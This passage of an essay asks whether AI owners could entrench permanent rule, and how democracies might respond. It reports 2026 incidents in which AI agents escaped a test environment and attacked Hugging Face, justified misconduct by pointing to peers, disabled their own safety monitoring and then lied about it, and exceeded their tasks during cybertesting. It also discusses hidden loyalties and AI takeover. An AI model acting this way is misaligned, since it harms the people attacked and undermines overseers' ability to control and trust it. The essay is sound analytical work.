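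To reach the position that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes, these owners would have to stop competing with each other, take control of at least one powerful state, and dominate or reach a settlement with all the other powerful states. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution. Governments would make that agreement, and they might treat the AI companies as mere suppliers.

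MacAskill thinks one country or alliance could pull far ahead of the others if AI speeds up its own development. He also points out that a single country could use AI to preserve its regime without ruling the world. Preserving a regime at home seems the more realistic route for an elite in the near future, but the regime would still have foreign enemies.

Those enemies would also make its AI harder to control. A dominant institution can spend years studying a system before using it, and can choose never to build a smarter one. A regime with an ambitious rival would fall behind if it did this. If their economies started out the same size, and caution held the regime's growth to 5% a year while the rival's economy grew by 10%, the rival's would be about ten times as large after fifty years. An elite without dominance would therefore have to make the most advanced AI obey, with little time to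 study it first.

### How reliably AI obeys

In 2026, AI developers often failed to keep their agents under control. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best-known case, agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the website that hosts open models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the agents found an unauthorized way to communicate, and that hundreds eventually joined in. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic.

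According to The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A regime that relied on AI officials to check each other would have to worry about this, because the agent treated its peers' misconduct as a reason to continue its own. OpenAI also described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

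When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model went beyond its task and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Such tests are designed to bring out dangerous abilities, and the usual safeguards were off, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. After other incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found only four cases of comparable severity, all of which it had already identified (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In those four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. That looks more like a misunderstanding than a revolt, but a regime's enemies could try to cause the same misunderstanding, for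 example by convincing its AI soldiers that a real coup was an exercise.

Developers catch some problems before releasing a model. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. But nobody can test a model in every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models are better at noticing signs that a situation is artificial, and may then behave differently. Finnveden and colleagues expected that testers could remove such signs if they were at least as capable as the AI they were testing. Human testers may no longer be that capable, so a regime would probably need AI testers and a way to be sure of their loyalty.

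METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their training or safeguards. They relied on Anthropic's internal report, which they found far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their conclusion would not reassure a ruler who needs AI capable enough to run an army, since it rests mainly on the models' limited abilities.

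Anthropic's interpretability team reached a similar view of the training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A regime meant to last for centuries would constantly face situations that its AI's training had not covered. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. The team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, as Finnveden and colleagues hoped someone would.

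Some researchers are more optimistic. David Dalrymple, who directs a program at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Others argue that developers can learn from repeated failures because models improve gradually. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the theory of why elites shared the vote, wrote in the Korea Times article that he saw no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He blames the recent incidents on training that rewards models for narrow measures of success. If he is right, developers could fix much of the problem, but the fix would also make AI more useful to a dictator.

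The evidence from 2026 shows that AI does not yet meet the condition in *AGI and Lock-in*, but it doesn't rule out that AI could meet it later. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that alignment was unsolved and might take a lot of time and effort to solve. They also argued that failing to solve it would probably not bring back ordinary politics. They expected that if people kept building more capable AI without learning to control it, misaligned AI would end up ruling the world, and the elite would lose power along with everyone else.

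This reply holds only if people keep handing power to AI they can't control. A ruler who had watched AI agents switch off their own monitoring might keep human officers in charge of the army, and those officers could still refuse orders or stage a coup. Ordinary politics would continue as long as rulers remained cautious. But a cautious ruler might be at a disadvantage if a rival state automated its army first.

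### Quarrels, second thoughts and rivals

Even if AI were perfectly obedient, the people commanding it could still fight each other. Ten billionaires who ruled together, each with a tenth of the robot army, could go to war as aristocrats have in the past. If one of them commanded the whole army, he would no longer need the other nine. Making everyone in charge a copy of the same person might not help either. Finnveden and colleagues warn that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. MacAskill's government of Stalins might therefore be less united than he suggests.

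Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement is a larger obstacle to a lasting institution than cost, but that AI might help resolve disagreements. The ten billionaires could design an AI together, train it to enforce a compromise and give it control of the army. None could then break the agreement. But each would first need to be sure the AI was not secretly loyal to one of the others, and the audits researchers have tried so far often miss such loyalties.

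A ruler could also change their mind. The Spanish king Juan Carlos inherited nearly all of the dictator Franco's powers in 1975 and used them to help establish a democracy. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power, but doesn't expect it, because people who seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or cruel, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. Rulers might even alter their own minds to make their views permanent. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not later change, in which case the regime's subjects would have to hope that the ruler or an heir relented.

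Rival powers are the hardest problem for an elite that rules only part of the world. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether several immortal regimes with conflicting values would fight until one destroyed the others, leaving the future as unsettled as the course of evolution. MacAskill's paper describes two ways to avoid this. Countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's military AI would do. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but new weapons eventually overcame them. MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent once there was nothing left to invent, especially if the powers were in different star systems.

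Until then, no regime could be sure that its rivals would not find a better weapon. A stable balance would protect each regime from foreign liberators as well as conquerors, removing one of the outside pressures that helped bring down earlier elites.

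## How democracies could take control back, before and after AGI

An elite's rule is permanent only if nobody, including voters, can undo it later. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanence also has to explain why every realistic way to correct the situation would fail. A long delay would not prove permanence, since people who have not regained their influence by a certain date might still do so later. But people can also keep formal authority after losing any real influence.

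This is a reasonable test for the claim that the public could no longer reclaim control (5), but it is not a reason to wait, because proof that correction had failed would come too late to help. Democracies have several ways to take power back from owners, and AGI would affect each of them differently.

### Breaking up companies

A court can order a dominant company to split into competitors. In May 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that divided Standard Oil, which refined most of America's oil, into 34 companies. This ended its central control of the industry, but John D. Rockefeller received shares in the successors and grew richer as those shares rose in value. A breakup can therefore reduce a company's power without making its owners poorer.

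The case of the telephone company AT&T shows how long it can take to break up a company. The government sued in November 1974, the two sides settled in January 1982, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in January 1984. Competition then brought down the price of long-distance calls. ChatGPT had been out for only four years in November 2026, so if a case against an AI company took nine years, the industry might be unrecognizable by the end.

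AI companies would be easier to split than oil companies in one way, because every successor could have a copy of the same model, while a refinery can go to only one. The chips would still have to be divided, so each new company would have less compute than a foreign rival that stayed whole. A government in an arms race might not accept that. Trammell and Patel mention an opposite proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests merging the leading AI projects into a few very large companies, or even one, with publicly traded shares and utility-style regulation.

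### Taxing capital and inheritance

Britain introduced a modern estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, which had risen to 80% by 1949. The richest 1% owned around two-thirds of the country's wealth before the First World War and about a fifth by 1980. Wars and other taxes contributed to this fall along with the estate duty. Still, the owners of large fortunes did not stop elected governments from taxing inheritances heavily for decades.

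Full automation would remove one drawback of redistribution, which is that high taxes can discourage work. If a government taxes a surgeon's income at 80% today, she may work less or retire early, and fewer patients get treated. Robots would work just as much if their owner paid more tax. But a tax on capital would still discourage saving, and Trammell and Patel expect this to do more damage than it does now. Today growth depends mainly on better technology, but in a fully automated economy it would also depend on how much people saved and invested in new machines.

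The larger problem is that capital could leave more quickly. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines where they are but puts all new investment into the low-tax country. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after almost a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but in less than a year if it earns 100%. Robot factories also would not need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space.

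Governments have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy as a result. The threat worked because the American economy was much larger than the Swiss one. After full automation, a tax haven that attracted most of the world's new investment could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and might threaten them militarily.

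Some taxes would be harder to escape or would do less harm. Owners can't move land and other natural resources abroad, but these earn too little of the world's income for a tax on them to reduce inequality much. Trammell and Patel prefer to tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. But it would collect little from owners who stopped aging. A government could require them to spend a minimum amount each year, as American law already does with charitable foundations.

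### Giving the public a share

The public could become an owner instead of taxing owners. Alaska's voters created a fund in 1976 to invest part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. The dividend is popular but not secure. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, because oil revenue had fallen. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money, so the legislature decides each year how much to pay.

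The Alaska Permanent Fund holds roughly $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or around $108,000 each. A national fund with as much per person would need about $37 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. Buying that many shares would be easier before automation, because afterward owners would expect far higher profits and ask far higher prices. A fund that bought early would grow along with the other owners' wealth. But it would not control a company whose founder kept most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

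A government can also take over a whole company, but this gives the public control only if the public already controls the government. Saudi Arabia acquired the oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. It has earned enormous sums from the company since, and the royal family decides how to spend them.

AGI could make nationalization easier. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated their own board by threatening to leave. A company run by AI would have few employees whose departure mattered, so a government that seized its data centers and model weights could keep it running. For the same reason, a president who wanted the company for himself would need less help. Trammell and Patel note that even if the state owned all capital, competing AI managers could run the economy, and citizens would receive regular payments. Those citizens would depend entirely on whoever controlled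 the state.

### Rights over training data

One person has almost no bargaining power with an AI company, because removing a few pages from the training data doesn't noticeably change the model. Chan and colleagues proposed a data trust that would bargain for everyone. A national board would collect web text and human feedback, license them to commercial developers, and demand a percentage of the revenue from the resulting models. Writers or musicians could similarly use a collective license, with one organization collecting the fees and dividing them among its members.

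The payments would be small at first. A 5% royalty on Anthropic's revenue, which was about $68 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, would raise $3.4 billion a year, or about $10 per American. If that revenue grew a hundredfold because AI had replaced most workers, the same royalty would come to about $1,000 each. The main attraction of a royalty is that the payments would grow as people lost their jobs.

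The trust would hide signatures in its data to check that developers used only that data. These could be unusual phrases that a model trained on the data should complete in a particular way. Inspectors would also rerun parts of the training. Chan and colleagues admit that developers might find ways around these checks. A company that owned its data centers could pass the inspection and then secretly train the model further on other text.

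Canada has had a collective payment of this kind since 1999, a levy on blank cassettes and CDs that goes to musicians and record companies. It raised about C$38 million in 2004, the year a court ruled that it could not cover digital music players. By 2016, hardly anyone was buying blank CDs and the levy brought in less than C$3 million, even though the musicians' rights had not changed.

Rights over training data could lose their value in a similar way. A developer needs the text to train a model but not to run it, so a writer who withdraws permission after training does not make the model worse. The model can also generate training data for later models, and a competitor can train its own model on those outputs without seeing the original text. Chan and colleagues therefore thought a trust should start early, while developers still depended on human data.

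Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. But Everalbum was small, and few people depended on its models. A government would hesitate to delete a system that ran its hospitals and air defenses. Once such a system exists, the public would need a share of its profits, the right to use it, or enough compute to run a copy. Paying people for the text it was trained on would not give them any of these.

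### Taxing the use of AI

Governments now raise much of their money from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital earns 40% of income, less than 10% when it earns 90%, and 1% when it earns 99%.

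Irwin and his co-authors propose to replace some of this revenue with a token tax, a surcharge on the text a model processes and produces. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar it billed. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so Argentina could collect tax on a model that runs in Texas. The tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging firms from investing in AI.

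Cloud companies would check how many tokens each model had used. If the count looked wrong, the tax office could charge a standard rate for that type of model, or demand access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and his co-authors concede that, of these methods, only access to the model's inner workings would work reliably today. A firm could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own chips, unless governments tracked who owned advanced chips.

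AGI would make cheating easier to detect, because AI auditors could examine every bill. But it would move most of the work inside companies. If robots designed, built and delivered a car without selling any tokens to the buyer, a tax on final token sales would raise nothing from the sale, so the government would have to tax the car. Trammell and Patel think the least harmful tax in a simple model of an automated economy is a flat tax on all consumption, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone. The payments would support people without wages, but a small group could still end up owning nearly all the capital.

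A stronger country may also stop small countries from taxing its companies. Canada planned a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. Irwin and his co-authors suggest that a group of countries as large as the European Union could better resist such pressure.

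### Public compute and open models

A government can also pay for an alternative that anyone may use. In 1998 the company Celera set out to decode the human genome and sell access to the results. A publicly funded project was already decoding it and posting its data online, usually within a day. The two announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera could not charge much for data that was largely free elsewhere, and it released its own data in 2005.

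The AI equivalent would be a public data center whose models anyone could download. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion weights, together with its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. It was far from the best model available. The center's supercomputer has about 10,000 advanced chips, while Google owned about 500 times as much compute at the end of 2025. A public AI project would also have to catch up with companies that kept improving their models, whereas the genome stayed the same while scientists decoded it.

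In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments could measure and limit the compute behind advanced AI because only a handful of companies make the specialized hardware. He wants them to use this power to prevent AGI, and also calls for public and nonprofit development of AI tools that people can control. A government could use the same power to reserve some chips for universities and public agencies. This would become harder if the owners of AI learned to make good chips without today's suppliers.

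### Deciding whom government AI must obey

All these measures need someone to enforce them. If an AI company refuses to pay a tax or split up, the government ultimately sends police officers. For this to work with robot officers, they would have to obey the court that gave the order, even if that company had built them.

South Korea recently showed how much can depend on whether soldiers obey orders. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders stalled or did not carry out orders to drag legislators out, which gave parliament time to use its legal power to end martial law. Within hours of the declaration, all 190 members present voted to do so. The constitutional court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

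Military AI would be reluctant to obey illegal orders only if somebody had trained it to be. A law could require it to refuse orders that a court or parliament had declared illegal, and to accept major orders only from several officials together. The law could also require the army to buy from competing suppliers and let outside inspectors check the AI for secret loyalties. With AGI, such rules might be stricter than any human army's, because a machine could check every order against the law and would have no career to protect. But one secret change to the model could disable the rules in every robot at once, so they would have to be in place and tested before machines replaced most soldiers.

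### The United States in late 2026

American politicians began to take AI much more seriously in 2026, but had passed little legislation by December. In an Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Eleven AI bills passed a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the work, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

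On September 12, Dario Amodei called for the whole AI industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI agreed. Two days later, Trump rejected the idea and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At the end of the month, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement created no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

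The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. People can use these deadlines to check whether the companies keep their promises. But voluntary promises are not public control, because the companies can withdraw them.

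Subscribers to the companies' chatbots turned to antitrust law instead, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. They claimed that the companies' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The suit shows that private citizens can still take the most powerful AI companies to court. But if the subscribers win, rivals may find it harder to cooperate on safety, and that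 would not spread ownership or control.

The midterm elections on November 3 changed the balance of power more than any of this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, and states may act before Congress does.

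*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
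| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government testers inside companies, and allows limits on how fast AI abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills and has one Republican sponsor, but most of it would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, which would be July 2028 if it became law in January 2027. Trump could also veto any of the three bills. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if everyone voted.

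Trump used a different kind of public power over Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, he and Vice President Vance pressed the company's directors to bring back Jensen Huang, and by November 23 the board had reversed its earlier decision not to. A president could therefore change who ran the world's leading AI chip company without the involvement of any court or legislature.

Together, these events are good evidence that American voters can still replace their leaders and put AI on the agenda. They are much weaker evidence that a democracy can take power away from AI's owners, because nobody has yet made a determined attempt. The three proposals mainly address dangerous models and, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would not redistribute ownership or settle whom military AI must obey.

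### How much time there is

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. An army might take years to rewrite its procedures and trust a new system, even if the system were ready today. If this is right, a long time could pass between the first AGI and an economy or army that no longer needs people. During that time, workers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders. Kapoor and his co-authors want to use the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

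Slow change may give democracies time to respond, but they would still have to act, and the delay would not protect everyone equally. Legislatures and courts are organizations too, and they may adapt more slowly than an AI company that already uses its own models for most of its work. A war could also push an army to automate within months.

### Which means would fail first

Rights over training data would probably fail first, and are already weakening as AI companies generate more of their own data. Breaking up AI companies and building public models would become less useful once one company improved its AI faster than a court could hear a case or a public laboratory could copy its work. Taxes on capital and AI use could last longer, especially if many countries coordinated them. A country acting alone would lose much of the revenue once owners could rebuild their factories abroad within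 a year.

Public ownership might still work after taxes fail, because a government can seize a data center on its own soil even if the owner has stopped paying. Seizure would work as long as the police obeyed the government and the government answered to voters, so control over whom the machines obey would be the last protection to fail.

A coup could upset this order. If one person secretly gained control of the machines that did the policing, every other measure would fail at once, even taxes and public funds that had worked well. Democracies therefore need to act early to secure the protection that would normally last longest, while human soldiers can still refuse to help someone dismantle it.

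## Whether superintelligence would end the elite's hold

According to the last premise (6), superintelligence would end the elite's rule and nothing else would. The second half is doubtful, because voters, courts and soldiers who refuse orders might also end it if they act early enough. Whether the first half is true depends on who controls the superintelligence. There are three possibilities:

- The elite controls it. The group that already runs the best AI builds something far more intelligent, and it obeys them. Rebels would then face an opponent that could predict their plans and win over their supporters.
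- A rival controls it. Another company, a general or a foreign state builds it first, or seizes it, and replaces the old elite.
- No human controls it. AI makes the important decisions, either because it escaped control or because people gave it the authority.

The elite would become harder to remove if it controlled superintelligence. It would lose power if a rival or the AI itself took over, but the public would regain that power only if the rival answered to voters or the AI chose to give people a say.

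### If the elite keeps control

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, describes a rich society in which nobody can rise. AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, so fortunes stay about as unequal as they were when AGI arrived. People owe their standing to something a relative did before then. Someone might cite an uncle who was on the technical staff at OpenAI, much as a noble family might cite an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field.

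Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes this description in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* and gives eight reasons to doubt it. He thinks it fairly likely that governments would step in, since voters may accept billionaires while the economy needs them but be less willing to accept immortal plutocrats who do nothing. He adds that new ranks could form after AGI. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested $25,000 from a public payment would end the year with $25 million. The largest gap might then be between people who started saving early and people born later.

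In a later post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander called rule by oligarchs "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and plenty for all. He gave no calculation to support this. In *Open Thread 415* he said he takes oligarchy and coups by AI executives seriously. He doubts only that ordinary employees of AI companies would become a ruling class, because their main advantage is company stock, which other people can buy too.

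Owning stock might not bring power. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, a committee of officials and business leaders controls the AI. Tycoons become extremely rich but rank below the committee, and they keep their money only because the committee leaves property law in place.

Trammell and Patel also assume, without showing, that property would survive. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on LessWrong, says the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy galaxies comes from a lack of imagination. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting legal ownership over a superintelligence to waving an index card at the sea.

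Alexander defended the assumption in a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*. He thinks AI may keep following the kinds of instructions it gets today, such as to serve its users, obey the law and defer to a board. He argues that the people in charge would mostly be rich, and that nobody would have time to design a new economic system during such a rapid change. He also thinks a chief executive would find it hard to make the AI serve him alone. The executive would have to replace the staff who train it with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then spend months changing every important model without anyone alerting the government. Another commenter objected that a whole company might turn its AI against outsiders more easily than a chief executive could turn it against the company.

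If property survives, people could still prevent a permanent ranking. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticizes a scenario in which everyone receives a claim to resources in space and the rich buy up other people's claims. Similarly, after the Soviet Union fell, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. A government could forbid such sales, as American law forbids people to sign away their Social Security benefits. It could also distribute most of the resources later, so that people born after AGI would get some.

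### If a rival takes over

An AI that obeys whoever legally owns it would be easy to confiscate. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes a scenario in which a government changes the names in a database of shareholders. The AI that runs the arms maker Raytheon registers that generals and members of Congress now fill its board, and continues building missiles. The former owners can't organize a strike, and the people they put out of work have no reason to help them.

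An argument from LessWrong compares AI's owners to the senators of ancient Rome. From about 200 BC, senators used slaves captured in Rome's wars to run large estates, and small farmers could not compete. Many fell into debt, or sold their land and rented it back. In the third and fourth centuries AD, emperors tied many farm workers to the land, making them forerunners of the medieval serfs. The senators had defeated the free poor, but they depended on soldiers from outside their own class, many of them foreign. Military commanders gradually took over political decisions. By the eighth century, military aristocracies ruled most of what had been the western empire, and the senators no longer existed as a ruling class.

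On this view, AI could replace the soldiers. The owners would use it to control everyone else, and would come to depend on it or on whoever commanded it. A group that won command of the best AI might then shut down every competing project and seize the other owners' wealth, since a rival with money could build another AI. After the general Sulla won a Roman civil war, he similarly had wealthy opponents killed and took their property.

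Roman history shows that people with weapons can dispossess people with property, but it is poor evidence that an elite would fall quickly. Senators remained rich and influential for more than six centuries after 200 BC, and the eastern half of the empire survived until 1453. When the western senators fell, the serfs came under new lords and were not freed.

Roman soldiers also had ambitions of their own, and a commander might want land for himself and his men. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners would not pursue ambitions of its own, so the comparison works only if AI disobeys, as some agents did in 2026, or if a human rival gains command of it.

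Carvalho mentions another elite that lost its position, the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan. They were superb swordsmen, but conscripted peasants with modern rifles could beat them. Rifles made a government depend on large numbers of ordinary men, who could refuse to fight. Robot soldiers would make it depend on them less, so a new elite that came to power with robot soldiers would need the public even less than the old elite did.

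### If no human is in control

AI systems might take control of everything except human owners' money. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property. He argues that they would come to rely on property law and would not rob or kill people, because doing so would undermine a system they valued. Mowshowitz objects that AI systems could agree to respect each other's property and still take people's, as has often happened to groups with wealth but no power. If Assadi is right, today's owners might keep their wealth but would lose their hold on power.

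Losing power to AI could be worse for everyone than being ruled by an elite, though Davidson (2025) tentatively concluded in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that rule by AI would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI only for good behavior and can monitor it far more closely. A person who seizes the world is also likely to be more ruthless than most, and might be vengeful or sadistic.

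Davidson recognizes that an AI that seizes power is not a typical AI either. Its training must have failed in at least one respect, because its developers wanted it to stay under human control. The disagreement is largely about what else would have failed. An AI that had learned to care about people but not to accept their authority could be a fairly kind ruler. But if the same flaw in training had kept it from learning either, its goals might have nothing to do with human welfare. Davidson also worries that future models will learn mostly from automatically graded tasks, which reward constant progress and efficient use of resources. A ruler with only those drives might fill the world with efficient factories and leave no room for people.

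A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people who had discussed the question before had generally concluded the opposite. The incidents of 2026 also weaken Davidson's case, which relied partly on how kind and honest AI models seemed in early 2025. But the cruelty of human dictators is well documented, and Carvalho too suspects that tyranny by AI's owners might not be much better than a catastrophe caused by AI itself.

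### Whether people would hand over power willingly

Humans might also give up control on purpose. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles a common argument for self-driving cars, that if AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, insisting on human decisions will cause more deaths.

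Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but also that humans should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. That would take control over who gets what away from both an elite and voters.

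Other AI leaders opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He said he had also warned against AI companies seizing power. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

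The distinction between doing a job and governing is clear for self-driving cars, because people still write the traffic laws. It is less clear for a hospital AI that decides which patient gets a donated liver. The AI is doing a job if doctors and legislators have chosen the criteria, but it has started to govern if it also chooses the criteria because its choices save more lives. Many such decisions could move to AI one at a time without anyone voting to let it govern.

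In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz opposes a handover too, but he expects strong pressure toward one and thinks that rejecting it is not a plan. In his view, all the known alternatives look worse in some way once superintelligence exists. He concludes that people should not build superintelligence until they have a better plan.

The executives agree that humans should stay in charge, but that also leaves open which humans. Mark Zuckerberg could command a superintelligence alone and still satisfy Wang's principle. Amodei's demand for democratic control would rule that out. But he and his six co-founders hold a majority of the votes at Anthropic, and no law yet puts a superintelligence under public control.

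### How soon superintelligence might follow AGI

An elite could rule for generations before superintelligence only if superintelligence came decades after AGI. Superintelligence might also come first. AGI, as defined here, must be able to do manual work, and robots that can replace plumbers at the same cost may take longer to develop than software that is smarter than every scientist. In that case, superintelligence would arrive while many people still had jobs, and its owners could use it to take power before automation was complete.

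Most of the evidence about the gap concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for two more years, models would manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

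These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Superintelligence would have to be far better than people at strategy and choosing research directions, so progress on long programming tasks may not be enough to reach it.

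METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. Its best guess, as Rodriguez summarizes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

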